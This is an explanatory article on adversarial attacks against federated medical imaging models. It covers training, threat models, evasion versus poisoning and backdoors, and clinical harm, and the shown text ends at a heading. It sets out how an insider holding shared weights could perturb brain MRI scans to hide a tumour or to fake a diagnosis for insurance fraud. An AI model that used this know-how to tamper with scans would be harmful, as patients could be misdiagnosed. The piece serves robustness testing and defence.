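# Adversarial attacks on federated medical imaging models at the time of diagnosis

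## How hospitals train and use a shared imaging model

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model across several institutions, which exchange the model's weights, or updates to them, but not patient data. In medical imaging, the institutions are usually hospitals, and the model might look for bleeding on a head CT or outline a tumour on a brain MRI. The weights are the numbers, often millions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns a scan into an output. Each hospital holds a copy. An attacker who can read one copy can calculate small changes to a scan that make the model misread it. The attacker can do this at inference time, when the trained model reads new patients' scans, without having tampered with the training.

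Hospitals use federated training mainly because privacy law or their contracts often prevent them from pooling scans, and the alternative is for each to train alone. *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (Garcia-Dias, Triay Bagur and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review of 160 articles on the benefits of federated training. Where a hospital's own model fell short of clinical viability, decentralised training brought median gains of 7.6 to 27 percentage points. Where federated and pooled training both reached viability, the median difference between them was only 0.7 to 1.5 points.

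### One round of training

The standard algorithm is Federated Averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, designed for mobile phones. A central server starts a round by sending the current weights, w_t, to the participating institutions, which the literature calls clients. With thousands of phones the server picks a random fraction of them each time; a group of ten hospitals can simply use all ten. Each client trains the model for a few passes over its own data and sends back its new weights. The server then averages what it receives, a step known as aggregation, and gives each client a say in proportion to its number of training examples:

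$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here K is the number of clients, n_k is the number of examples at client k, n is the total, and the last term is the set of weights that client k returned.

Suppose hospital A has 6,000 scans, B has 3,000 and C has 1,000. After local training, one weight is 0.50 in A's model, 0.20 in B's and −0.10 in C's. The server averages these values in proportion to each hospital's share of the scans, so the new shared value is 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.1 × (−0.10) = 0.35. A plain average would be 0.20, so weighting by scan count shifts the model towards the largest hospital's patients. The server repeats this calculation for every weight and starts the next round with the results.

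The hospitals have to begin each round from the same weights. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random weights, the result performed poorly. The average of two networks with the same starting weights did better on the full training set than either network alone. The method therefore depends on giving every hospital an identical copy of the model, and a designer cannot remove this step to improve security.

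| Moment | What the server holds | What each hospital holds |
|---|---|---|
| The round begins | Shared weights w_t | The same w_t |
| Local training | w_t | Its own version, drifting from the others |
| After upload | Every hospital's version | Its own version |
| After aggregation | New shared weights | Its own version, until the next broadcast |
| After the last round | Final weights | The same final weights, ready to read patients' scans |

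In this arrangement, no hospital sees another hospital's version of the model, but each one sees the shared model at every round and could keep every copy. McMahan and colleagues raised the possibility of using cryptography to hide individual updates from the server. The hospitals would still see the shared model, because they need it to continue training.

Real platforms create more copies of the model. FLIP, the open-source system that Garcia-Dias and colleagues built, stores model checkpoints at its central hub. Each hospital sends out weight updates, patient counts, summary metrics and logs, but keeps its images and individual records. FLIP also offers federated evaluation, in which the hub sends a finished model to each site for scoring and gets no weights back, so a hospital can receive the model without having contributed to its training. Swarm Learning, a peer-to-peer alternative,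 has no permanent server and elects a new leader each round.

Three well-known variants change how the hospitals train or what they share. *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks* (Li, Sahu and colleagues, 2018) introduces FedProx, which adds a penalty of (μ/2)‖w − w_t‖² to each hospital's training objective to keep the local weights w near the shared weights w_t. *FedBN* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) keeps the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network, at each hospital and averages only the other layers, so each hospital's model can adapt to the intensity and contrast of its own scanners. *Federated Learning with Personalization Layers* (Arivazhagan, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2019) introduces FedPer, which shares the early layers and keeps the final ones private.

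FedAvg and FedProx give every hospital the same final model. FedBN and FedPer are forms of personalised federated learning, in which each client gets a somewhat different model. The difference may be modest. In FedPer's main image experiments with ResNet-34, a common network of 16 blocks, only the last block and the classifier layer differed between clients.

### The path of a scan

A scanner saves its images in DICOM, the standard format for medical images, and sends them to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), the archive where radiologists open scans. The PACS or a routing program sends a copy to the software that runs the model. This software crops, resizes and rescales the image into the array of numbers the model takes as input, runs the model, and returns the output to the PACS, the radiologist's worklist or the reporting system. The radiologist looks at the scan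 and signs a report, which the treating doctor acts on.

The resizing and rescaling are worth testing because the model never receives the image the radiologist sees. Garcia-Dias and colleagues describe a preprocessing fault that fed a model sideways chest radiographs. Every performance figure dropped, but no error message appeared.

For training, FLIP copies scans from the archive into a separate research image store at the hospital, where the training software reads them. Joining a federated project therefore does not by itself put a model into clinical use. *Federated Learning for Large Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) notes that clinical use needs its own connection to the archive, through standard interfaces that do not disrupt the radiologists' work.

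Hospitals can use the model's output at several points in care. As a second reader, the model marks findings or gives an opinion on a scan that a radiologist also reads in full. In triage, it moves a suspected emergency up the worklist before anyone has looked at the scan. Hardian Health's *FDA-listed AI/ML-enabled medical devices*, which covers AI devices authorised in the United States, includes a product named Brainomix 360 Triage ICH (intracranial haemorrhage). In automatic reporting, the software drafts a report for a radiologist to correct or issues one on its own. Independent human reading decreases from the first of these uses to the last, and so does the chance that somebody catches a wrong output.

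### How much is in clinical use

Federated imaging models rarely reach routine care, according to Garcia Santa Cruz, Shoshtarian Malak and colleagues in *From Data to Value*. Reviewers' estimates of deployment are all low, but they differ by a factor of four. Pitsik, Shishkin and colleagues (2026), in *Federated learning in healthcare*, judged 25 of 772 health studies (3.2%) to be real-world deployments. An earlier review of 612 studies, cited in *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026), found 5.2%. Garcia-Dias and colleagues cite another review, in which ten of 107 studies reported deployment. *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, a review from January 2026, gives 13% and describes imaging as the closest to readiness.

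These figures are shares of published studies, not of hospitals or of models in use. The reviews also cover different literatures and apply different criteria. The review *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction* found that nine of 22 studies used data that really came from several sites.

Santos and Keane (2026), in *Federated Learning Authenticity Standard for Healthcare*, propose a scale that would make such counts comparable. At level 0, one institution trains alone. At level 1, researchers split a single dataset into simulated hospitals, and at level 2 they pool data from real hospitals and then divide it again. Level 3 is the first at which separate institutions keep their own data and train across their own firewalls. Level 4 adds standard data formats and automation, and level 5 adds continuous training inside live clinical systems. A study can therefore be truly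 federated, at level 3, even if no doctor has ever seen its model's output.

*Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI* (2026) describes most implementations of federated learning in medical imaging as simulations. This matters a good deal when judging an attack experiment, because simulated hospitals created by randomly splitting one dataset share scanners and patient populations, so their models are probably more alike than those of real hospitals would be.

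Large live federations exist, and Garcia-Dias and colleagues single out FeTS, a brain-tumour project that trained on 6,314 cases across 71 sites. They also warn against using the number of installations to judge how much federated training takes place. The German network RACOON has software at all 38 university hospitals, but its published federated training used six of them and 582 lung CT scans. Garcia-Dias and colleagues' own demonstration linked two sites, in Britain and Thailand, and used synthetic chest X-rays. Paperwork explains part of the delay in deployment. *Federated Learning for Large Models in Medical Imaging* estimates that agreements between institutions often take 6 to 12 months. This evidence suggests that attacks on federated models in daily clinical use are, for now, mostly a future risk.

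### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial perturbation is a change an attacker makes to an input so that a model gives a wrong output. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the test allows. Testers usually measure it with either the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel, or the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For example, changing each of 10,000 pixels by 0.01 has an L-infinity size of 0.01 but an L2 size of 1.0.

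A budget is also hard to interpret without the scale of the pixel values. If they run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.01 is about two and a half of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit image. On a CT scan whose software maps a range of 400 Hounsfield units (the CT scale of density) onto 0 to 1, the same budget is 4 units.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks by the stage at which they occur. An evasion attack alters inputs at inference time and leaves the model unchanged. A poisoning attack corrupts the training data or the model updates, which changes the model. A backdoor is a poisoning attack that makes the model err only when an input carries a chosen trigger, such as a small mark in one corner. The attacker must control both training data and later inputs.

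Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the victim's model. A white-box attacker knows the model fully, a grey-box attacker knows it partly, and a black-box attacker knows it only through its outputs or a substitute model. Vassilev and colleagues define white-box more strictly, requiring knowledge of the training data as well. By their definition, a hospital that holds the exact shared weights but has never seen the other hospitals' scans is a grey-box attacker. The looser definition is more useful for evasion, because calculating a perturbation requires the weights and the scan to be altered, but not the training data.

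### Why tiny changes add up

A linear classifier shows how this calculation works. It multiplies each pixel value x_i by a weight w_i, adds the products and a constant b, and labels the scan abnormal if the total is above zero:

$$s(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i + b$$

An attacker who wants a lower score subtracts ε from every pixel with a positive weight and adds ε to every pixel with a negative one. Each pixel then pushes the score down by ε|w_i|, and none of the pushes cancel. The total shift is

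$$|\Delta s| = \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i|$$

Take an image of 10,000 pixels with a mean absolute weight of 0.01. The absolute weights sum to 100, and with ε = 0.01 the score moves by 1.0. A scan with a bleed and a score of 0.6 drops to −0.4, and the classifier labels it normal. (The real shift is somewhat smaller if much of the image is black background, because a pixel at 0 cannot get darker.)

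Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.01 at random, and every weight has absolute size 0.01, the effects mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.01, a hundredth of the attacker's shift. A model that handles noisy scans well may therefore still be easy to attack.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed this linear account in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and tested it on a simple classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifier's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, a large budget that still leaves the digits readable to people. They argued that deep networks, though not linear overall, behave linearly enough for the same attack to work. For these networks, the attack uses the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which each pixel changes the output, instead of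 the weights.

Their account relies on the number of pixels, but *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) disputes that part of it. The paper argues that adversarial examples arise when the boundary between the classes lies close to the data, whatever the image size. It uses a toy example with two-dimensional images, in which many lines separate the two classes equally well but may not resist perturbation equally. The arithmetic above still holds, but it does not by itself show that larger images make a model more vulnerable, because they can also produce larger clean scores. A shift of 1.0 overturns a score of 0.6 but leaves a score of 5 on the same side of zero. Testers therefore have to measure a model's vulnerability rather than infer it from image size.

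To choose the direction of each change, the attacker needs the signs of the weights or, for a deep network, the signs of the gradient at that scan. Anyone who can read one hospital's copy of a FedAvg model can compute these signs exactly for every other hospital that uses the same final weights. With FedBN or FedPer, the attacker lacks part of the victim's network and must substitute layers from the copy they have, so the attack depends on whether enough of the signs agree.

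## How an attacker at diagnosis time differs from one in training

A threat model is a written description of the attacker that a test assumes. Robustness figures mean little without one, because a model can resist an outsider who has to guess its weights yet fail completely against a hospital that has a copy of them. For a shared imaging model, the description needs eight entries: the attacker's goal, position, knowledge, powers, timing, reach, persistence and visibility. Many researchers in federated learning security fill in these entries for someone who corrupts the training, so a tester who copies them will not be testing against an attacker who acts at diagnosis time.

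### Writing the eight entries

A description of the attacker's goal should name the input, its true label and the wrong label the attacker wants, for example a scan with a glioma (a type of brain tumour) that the model should label "no tumour". Evasion research calls this a targeted attack, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. In poisoning research, an untargeted attack instead lowers accuracy on all inputs, and a targeted attack causes errors only on chosen ones. A loosely worded goal can obscure which kind of attack the researchers ran. *Exploring adversarial attacks in federated learning for medical imaging* (Darzi, Dubost and colleagues, 2023) gives the goal as manipulating the fully trained global model so that it makes more errors, but the attacker in the study alters only test images and does not change the model.

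Position is whether the attacker is at one client, at the server, on the network between them, or outside the federation. Darzi and colleagues assume a hospital that has turned malicious or that an outsider has taken over. Knowledge covers the architecture, weights, preprocessing and data. The entry should give the version of the weights, since a hospital receives a new one every round.

For attackers in training, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, distinguish data poisoning, in which a client alters its training examples or labels, from model poisoning, in which it alters the training procedure or the update itself. Some of these attacks need little information. For example, a client can flip the sign of its own update without knowing anything about the other clients. Several stealthier attacks use statistics of the honest clients' updates, which the attacker has to get by eavesdropping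 or collusion. An attacker at diagnosis doesn't need other clients' updates. The attacker that Darzi and colleagues describe has no special privileges. It can query the model, calculate gradients and alter its own test images, but it cannot interfere with other hospitals' data or the aggregation.

A description of an attack's timing should separate when the attacker prepares from when the attacker acts. *The Hidden Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Medical Federated Learning*, a companion study by Darzi, Dubost and colleagues (2023), describes an attacker who behaves as an honest client throughout training but stores a noise pattern derived from the shared models of the last five or ten rounds. After training, the attacker uses that pattern as the starting point for altering scans. One step from the stored pattern took 0.217 seconds for a batch of meningioma images, compared with 3.423 seconds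 for a standard 20-step attack. However, the researchers appear to have updated the noise on the same test images in every round, so the time saved depends on the attacker already having those scans during training. That would be impossible for a patient who is first scanned a month later.

The two attackers differ most in how far their effects reach and how long they last. A model corrupted in training goes to every hospital in the federation and stays in use until someone retrains or replaces it. A perturbation added at diagnosis time affects only the scan that carries it, unless the attacker finds a single pattern that works on many scans. But the altered file can remain in the archive, where software may read it again alongside a later scan.

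Poisoning can leave traces in the updates and in the model's accuracy, although a small loss is easy to miss. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that could reach 85% accuracy but achieves only 78 to 82% under attack. Its operators have no run without an attack to compare it with, so they may assume the lower figure is the best the model can do. An evasion attack does not change the model's accuracy on ordinary scans.

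| Entry | Attacker in training | Attacker at diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Lower accuracy generally, or errors on chosen inputs | A wrong output on a particular scan |
| Position | A client that takes part in training | Anyone with a copy of the model, or a substitute, and a way to deliver a scan |
| Knowledge | Own data, usually the current shared weights, sometimes other clients' updates | The victim's weights or similar ones, and the preprocessing |
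| Powers | Changes training data, labels or updates | Changes pixels within a budget |
| Timing | Before the final weights exist | After deployment, though preparation can start earlier |
| Reach | Every hospital that installs the model | The scans the attacker can alter and deliver |
| Persistence | Until someone retrains or replaces the model | As long as the altered file stays in use |
| Visibility | In the updates, and possibly in test accuracy | Only in the scan and the model's output for it |

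### What each attacker changes

Write Δ_k for hospital k's update, meaning its locally trained weights minus the shared weights w_t that it started from. If hospital a is malicious and sends a false update, which a tilde marks here, FedAvg produces

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \neq a} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k + \frac{n_a}{n}\,\tilde{\Delta}_a$$

An attacker in training chooses a false update for its effect on the model's weights. Later, a hospital feeds the model an unaltered scan and gets a wrong answer because the weights are wrong.

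An attacker at diagnosis keeps the weights fixed and looks for a change δ to one scan x with true label y:

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; \ell\big(f_{w_A}(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Here f is the model, w_A is the attacker's copy of the weights, and ℓ is the loss, which grows as the output moves away from the true label. To get one particular wrong label, the attacker minimises the loss for that label instead. The victim runs the model with its own weights, w_V, on x + δ*. If w_A and w_V are identical and both sites prepare scans in the same way, the attacker can check on their own computer whether the attack works before sending anything. If the weights differ, success depends on whether the attack transfers to the victim's model. *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) searches for δ with projected gradient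 descent, which repeatedly takes a small step that raises the loss and then brings the image back within the budget.

These definitions help when a paper's wording is ambiguous. Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026) write in *Secure yet fragile* that perturbations at one client "propagate through federated aggregation", which describes poisoning. But the attacker they define commits evasion, altering an image to attack a model with given weights, and cannot modify aggregation. A reader who relied only on the first description would look for a remedy at the server.

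### What insiders and outsiders know

After training, hospitals use a federated model much as they would any other, but they are more exposed to evasion, mainly because every client has a copy of the weights. A company that trains a model centrally can keep the weights on its own servers and show customers only the outputs, so attackers have to query the model or use a substitute model.

Kim and colleagues set out how this depends on the training method:

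| Attacker | Each hospital trains alone | FedAvg | Personalised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider (a client) | Black-box: its own model is only a substitute | White-box: it has the victim's weights | Grey-box: it has related weights |
| Outsider | Black-box | Black-box | Black-box |

Personalised training keeps some of the benefit of learning from other hospitals' data while withholding part of the victim's model.

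Real attackers don't always fit the grid. Kim and colleagues built the outsider's substitute model by running FedAvg again with a different random seed, but few real outsiders could organise a second federation. Other outsiders know more than the grid allows. Fime and colleagues built their models on CLIP, a publicly available network that links images and text, and kept its image encoder frozen during training. Anyone can download that encoder, so an outsider would lack only the small classifier on top.

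The attacker may also be a hospital that has left the federation. Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, allow the attacker to be a current or a previous client. Removing a hospital from the federation stops new weights from reaching it but does not delete the ones it has. Its copy is the model in clinical use if it left after the last training round; otherwise the copy is out of date, and its usefulness to an attacker depends on how much later training changed the model. The same applies to a site that received a finished model only to evaluate it.

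Xiong and colleagues still call their attacker black-box because they assume that each client's local weights may differ from the victim's. They use FedProx, so this holds only if the victim runs its own locally trained version of the model rather than the final aggregate. If the victim runs the aggregate, the attacker is white-box. A tester therefore has to find out which weights the victim runs instead of relying on the black-box label.

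Karami, Nemati and colleagues (2025) write in *MedFedPure* that inference-time attacks require no access to the federated training process, but their formal threat model assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the weights. An attacker could get the weights without access to training if someone leaked or stole a finished model. But MedFedPure is a personalised system in which each hospital has its own mixture of three networks, so another participating hospital would not ordinarily have full knowledge of the victim's model. The assumption is reasonable as a worst case for testing a defence, but a hospital reading the result still needs to know who could have that knowledge. The most likely candidate is someone with access to the victim's own computers.

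### Why checks on updates miss an evasion attack

Robust aggregation replaces the server's average with a rule that limits the influence of outliers. With trimmed mean, the server takes each weight separately, discards the m highest and m lowest values, where m is the number of malicious clients it expects, and averages the rest. Suppose nine of ten equally large hospitals send values for one weight from 0.30 to 0.38, in steps of 0.01, and the tenth sends 5.0. The plain average is 0.806, but the trimmed mean with m = 1 is 0.345. Krum works on whole updates and keeps the one closest to its nearest neighbours.

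Update clipping limits the size of each client's update. In the version that Shejwalkar and colleagues call norm-bounding, the server multiplies any update Δ whose L2 norm exceeds a limit τ by τ/‖Δ‖, which reduces its norm to τ. This counters an attack that Zhang and colleagues describe, in which a malicious client trains a corrupted model and enlarges its update so that the corruption survives averaging. If ten hospitals are weighted equally and the server applies the average in full, the attacker multiplies its update by ten. If τ is the size of an ordinary update, clipping shrinks the attacker's update back to that size.

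All these rules take the clients' updates as their input. A hospital that plans to alter scans later can train honestly and send an ordinary update, so the server receives the same numbers whether or not the attack happens, and no calculation on them can tell the two cases apart. As Kim and colleagues point out, the attacker can compute the perturbation locally after training, unseen by the server and the other clients. The stored-noise experiments by Darzi and colleagues are consistent with this. The clients clipped their weights and added random noise in every round, but perturbations built by one client still fooled the others' models.

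Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the hospitals' updates, which makes it harder for a curious server to infer anything about one hospital's patients. Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026) note in *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* that it offers no protection against poisoning. It can also interfere with Krum and trimmed mean, which need to compare individual updates. It does nothing against evasion, because every hospital still receives the shared model in readable form.

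The choice of aggregation rule can affect evasion indirectly, because different rules produce different weights, some of which may be more vulnerable to evasion. The choice also affects accuracy. In a comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs, Krum reached 46.9% accuracy with 1,000 clients, while trimmed mean and the plain average both reached 86.6%. A federation may have good reasons to adopt robust aggregation, but it should measure evasion separately.

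### How many hospitals have to be malicious

The results of poisoning studies depend heavily on the share of clients the attacker controls. Shejwalkar and colleagues object that researchers have assumed shares of up to 25% when studying attacks and up to 50% when studying defences. For Google's Gboard keyboard, which has about a billion installations, 25% would mean controlling 250 million phones. They propose assuming at most 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the devices. At those levels, on three benchmark datasets, data poisoning lowered the accuracy of plain averaging by two points or less, and model poisoning lowered it by 3.7 to 10 points.

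Such percentages can't be applied to a small group of hospitals, where one hospital in ten is already 10%, a thousand times the proposed limit for model poisoning. Shejwalkar and colleagues treat federations of up to 100 institutions separately. In their experiments with 50 such clients, data poisoning was completely ineffective even against plain averaging. They also consider model poisoning unlikely among hospitals, because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software.

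Medical poisoning studies from 2026 still assume that a large share of participants are malicious. Karami, Kebriaei and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine robust federated learning for heterogeneous brain MRI using multisignal gradient fingerprinting*, simulated ten hospitals, first with three malicious and later with four, and some attackers enlarged their updates 30-fold. Alruwaili and Moulahi (2026), in *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats*, recommend simulating shares of 10% and 20% when testing against false labels. *Privacy-preserving multimodal federated learning pipeline for cyber-resilient healthcare systems* goes up to 30%, where the proposed system's score fell from 0.953 to 0.879. Simulations like these can show where a defence fails, but not how likely it is that four hospitals in ten would collude.

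A single bad site can still matter, though. Raggio and colleagues trained a model at four centres to generate CT images from brain MRI and replaced some or all of one centre's data with noise. At high noise levels, plain averaging left the federation unusable, while taking the median of the updates brought performance close to normal in most cases. This result may differ from Shejwalkar and colleagues' finding that data poisoning is harmless among institutions because one centre in four has far more weight in the average than one in 50, and because the task was different. A federation of ten hospitals is closer in size to four centres than to 50, so the larger experiment is weak evidence that it would be safe.

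The share of malicious clients does not matter for evasion. Xiong and colleagues stress that one attacker is enough, whatever the size of the federation. The argument that contracts and professional maintenance make a hostile hospital less likely still applies. It is weaker against a single dishonest employee or compromised computer, and each additional hospital is another place where either could occur.

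### Backdoors span both phases

A backdoor attacker acts during both training and diagnosis. In BadNets, the basic version described by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker adds a trigger pattern to some training images and changes the labels on those images to the one the attacker wants. In the distributed version, several malicious clients each train on only one fragment of the trigger, and the attacker presents the whole trigger at diagnosis.

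After training, a backdoor is easier to use than an ordinary perturbation because the attacker needs neither the weights nor a new calculation for each scan. The attacker could tell an accomplice which mark to add. But the attacker has to influence training first, and robust aggregation may catch the malicious update. Continued training by honest hospitals may also weaken the backdoor. Neurotoxin, another attack that Zhang and colleagues review, counters this by changing mainly the weights that honest clients rarely update.

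Some backdoors work without any change to the scan. Shejwalkar and colleagues distinguish artificial triggers, which someone has to add to the input, from semantic ones, which occur naturally, such as a striped background behind a car. A medical equivalent might be an implant or an artefact typical of one scanner. A test that adds small perturbations to clean scans would probably miss both kinds of trigger, so backdoors need a separate test. Poisoning can also make ordinary evasion easier, for example by undermining the training meant to make the model robust.

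### How the altered scan reaches the victim's model

In experiments, the altered scan simply arrives. Darzi and colleagues gave each client 100 test images per scenario. Xiong and colleagues assume that the attacker spreads altered images widely or sends them to a chosen victim, who then feeds them to the model. Kim and colleagues illustrate their attack with spam filters, where delivery is easy because anyone can send an e-mail. A hospital's imaging model has no open inbox of that sort. The chance that an attempted attack causes harm is a product of three terms:

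$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{delivery}) \times P(\text{wrong output} \mid \text{delivery}) \times P(\text{no correction} \mid \text{wrong output})$$

Attack success rates estimate the middle term alone. Many papers leave the other two open.

One way to attack is through the victim's own site. Fime and colleagues list local machines, imaging workstations and telehealth endpoints as places an attacker might compromise. If the attacker alters a scan before it enters the archive, the radiologist and the model both read the altered version. If the attacker alters only the copy sent to the model, the radiologist sees the original. The perturbation can then be larger because no person looks at the altered copy, but investigators could later compare it with the original.

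An attacker with this much access has simpler options, such as changing the model's output or substituting another patient's scan. They can probably also read the victim's model weights. In that case, federated training adds little risk, since a model bought from a vendor and installed on the same computers would be just as exposed. Federation matters mainly if the attacker can alter the victim's scans but cannot read the weights there, and gets them from another hospital instead.

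Scans also travel between sites, such as when a hospital refers a patient, a patient seeks a second opinion, or a clinic submits an insurance claim. An attacker at the sending site can alter the file without entering the victim's network, using the site's own copy of the shared model to design the alteration. Federated training helps the attacker most on this route, because the attacker would otherwise have to build a substitute model.

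This route is limited, however, because the attacker can alter only the scans they handle, and the sender's archive may still hold the originals. The attack also works only if the receiving hospital runs the shared model on imported scans, which a tester should confirm. For an insurance claim, the insurer would have to use the same model or a similar one. Converting or resizing the scans on arrival may also disrupt the perturbation, so a realistic test has to include those steps.

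### Motives and incidents

Darzi and colleagues discuss fraud in more detail than any other motive. In their example, an insurer uses an AI model to confirm diagnoses, and someone alters a scan so that the model falsely detects a tumour and the insurer pays. The attacker could instead submit another patient's real tumour scan, which requires no knowledge of machine learning, but an auditor might notice that the anatomy does not match. An altered scan still shows the right patient, and its owner can blame the model for the mistake.

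A saboteur usually wants the model to miss findings, or to make enough errors of any kind to discredit a hospital or a product. Poisoning is better suited to general damage, and Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest that a company might profit from a slight loss of accuracy in a competitor's service. To attack a particular patient, a saboteur would do better with evasion. An extortionist could threaten to alter scans unless paid, and might need only a few convincing demonstrations, because the hospital would struggle to prove that its other scans were clean.

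A good argument against all three is that an attacker could make money more directly. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that someone able to break into many phones could profit from stolen logins, bank fraud or ransomware. Likewise, an intruder on a hospital network could encrypt the archive and demand payment without studying the imaging model. The argument applies less to an insider who already sends scans to the victim and wants one particular result.

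Darzi and colleagues cite manipulated medical records and fake reports in radiology and pathology as evidence that the incentives are real, but these are conventional frauds. In the attack experiments, researchers play the attacker and use research datasets. None of this evidence includes a documented case of someone using an adversarial perturbation against a hospital's imaging model, federated or otherwise. The absence of such a case is weak reassurance, because a successful attack would look like an ordinary model error and few hospitals would investigate it as anything else. Few federated models are in routine clinical use, so attackers have also had few targets. A threat model should record the frequency of such attacks as unknown.

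### A completed threat model for ten hospitals

Suppose ten hospitals have trained a brain MRI classifier with FedAvg. It sorts scans into three tumour types and "no tumour", and every hospital has installed the same final weights. Hospital A sends patients to Hospital B, which uses the model as a second reader.

| Entry | Assumption for the test |
|---|---|
| Goal | The model labels a scan with a glioma "no tumour" |
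| Position | One employee or intruder at Hospital A, with no access to Hospital B or the server |
| Knowledge | The final weights, the architecture, the shared preprocessing code and Hospital A's own scans |
| Powers | Changes pixels in scans that Hospital A sends, by at most 0.01 in the L-infinity norm on a scale of 0 to 1; cannot change the model or its output |
| Timing | Hospital A trains honestly; the attacker acts after Hospital B has installed the model |
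| Delivery | Hospital A sends the scan with a referral, and Hospital B's software passes imported scans to the model |
| Reach | Patients whom Hospital A refers to the other nine hospitals |
| Persistence | The altered file stays in Hospital B's archive; the weights do not change |
| Visibility | Nothing unusual in the updates; a radiologist at Hospital B reads every scan in full, and Hospital A's archive holds the original |
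| Excluded | Poisoning, backdoors, theft of patient data and intrusion at Hospital B |

The tester can now build perturbations from the final weights and Hospital A's scans, then pass the altered files through Hospital B's import and preprocessing steps before they reach the model. Each of the ten hospitals should take a turn as the attacker, because their scanners and patients differ even though they all use the same weights.

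Changing one entry changes the test. If Hospital A left after round 30 of 50, the tester builds the perturbation on the weights from round 30 and evaluates it on the final model. If the federation uses FedBN, the attacker has to use Hospital A's normalisation layers in place of Hospital B's. If the attacker is an intruder at Hospital B, the tester uses Hospital B's exact weights, and can allow a larger perturbation budget if the radiologist never sees the altered copy of the image.

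## Which wrong outputs lead to misdiagnosis or late treatment

In the threat model for the ten hospitals, the attack succeeds when Hospital B's model labels a glioma scan "no tumour". The patient is harmed only if a doctor acts on that label or acts later because of it. No study appears to have followed patients through a deliberate attack of this kind. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) comes closest, testing a diagnosis model and human readers on adversarial images. Estimates of harm therefore have to come from ordinary AI errors, experiments with falsified AI output and models of reading queues.

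### Four kinds of error

Reading disease as healthy is usually the most dangerous error, because it can end the investigation. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a trial of chest X-ray software in five English hospital trusts, gives some idea of the delay. It analysed 93,326 X-rays and traced 558 lung cancers. The median time from X-ray to diagnosis was 38 days when the software and the human reader had both reported something abnormal, and 177 days when both had reported a normal X-ray. In the 22 cases where only the software had missed the abnormality, the median was 50 days, not significantly longer than 38.

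Cancers that nobody saw were probably smaller to begin with, so the missed reading caused only part of the difference. Still, the figures suggest that the delay depends mostly on whether the human reader makes the same mistake as the model.

A healthy scan misread as diseased leads to further tests. *Navigating the Spectrum*, a study of chest X-ray software, gives the examples of a needless CT scan for a lung nodule that isn't there and, in the worst case, a chest tube for a wrongly identified collapsed lung. The patient may also suffer considerable distress. A later test will often expose the mistake before treatment starts, which makes this error less dangerous on average than a missed disease. However, someone committing insurance fraud would attack the model specifically to produce this error.

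An attack's success rate doesn't show how many tumours the model missed and how many it gave the wrong type. Suppose two attacks each change the label on 60 of 100 glioma scans. The first changes 50 to "no tumour" and 10 to another tumour type, while the second changes 10 to "no tumour" and 50 to another type. Both have a success rate of 60%, but the first causes five times as many missed tumours. A patient whose report gives the wrong tumour type will still see a specialist, who may correct it. Testers should therefore publish the full table of true labels against the labels the model gives under attack.

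Some models outline a tumour instead of labelling the scan. A radiotherapy team may use the outline to aim treatment, and an oncologist may use its volume to judge whether the tumour is growing. If the outline is too small, part of the tumour may go untreated; if it is too large, healthy tissue may receive radiation. Testers commonly score outlines with the Dice coefficient, which compares the true region A with the predicted region B:

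$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

If a tumour occupies 1,000 voxels (the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels), an outline that covers 800 of them and no healthy tissue has a Dice score of 0.89, as does an outline that covers all 1,000 plus 250 voxels of healthy brain. The score can also be high when the model misses a tumour. If the patient has a second tumour of 20 voxels and the model outlines only the first, perfectly, the score is 0.99. A test of an outlining model should report missed tumour volume, wrongly included volume and the number of missed lesions separately. The reader experiments described below concern labels and marks, so they can't be used to estimate how often clinicians correct an altered outline.

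When a model puts a scan in the wrong place in the reading queue, the only harm comes from delay. The radiologist still reads the scan and may read it correctly, but by then a patient with a brain bleed, for example, has waited behind patients with nothing urgent.

### How far wrong output sways radiologists

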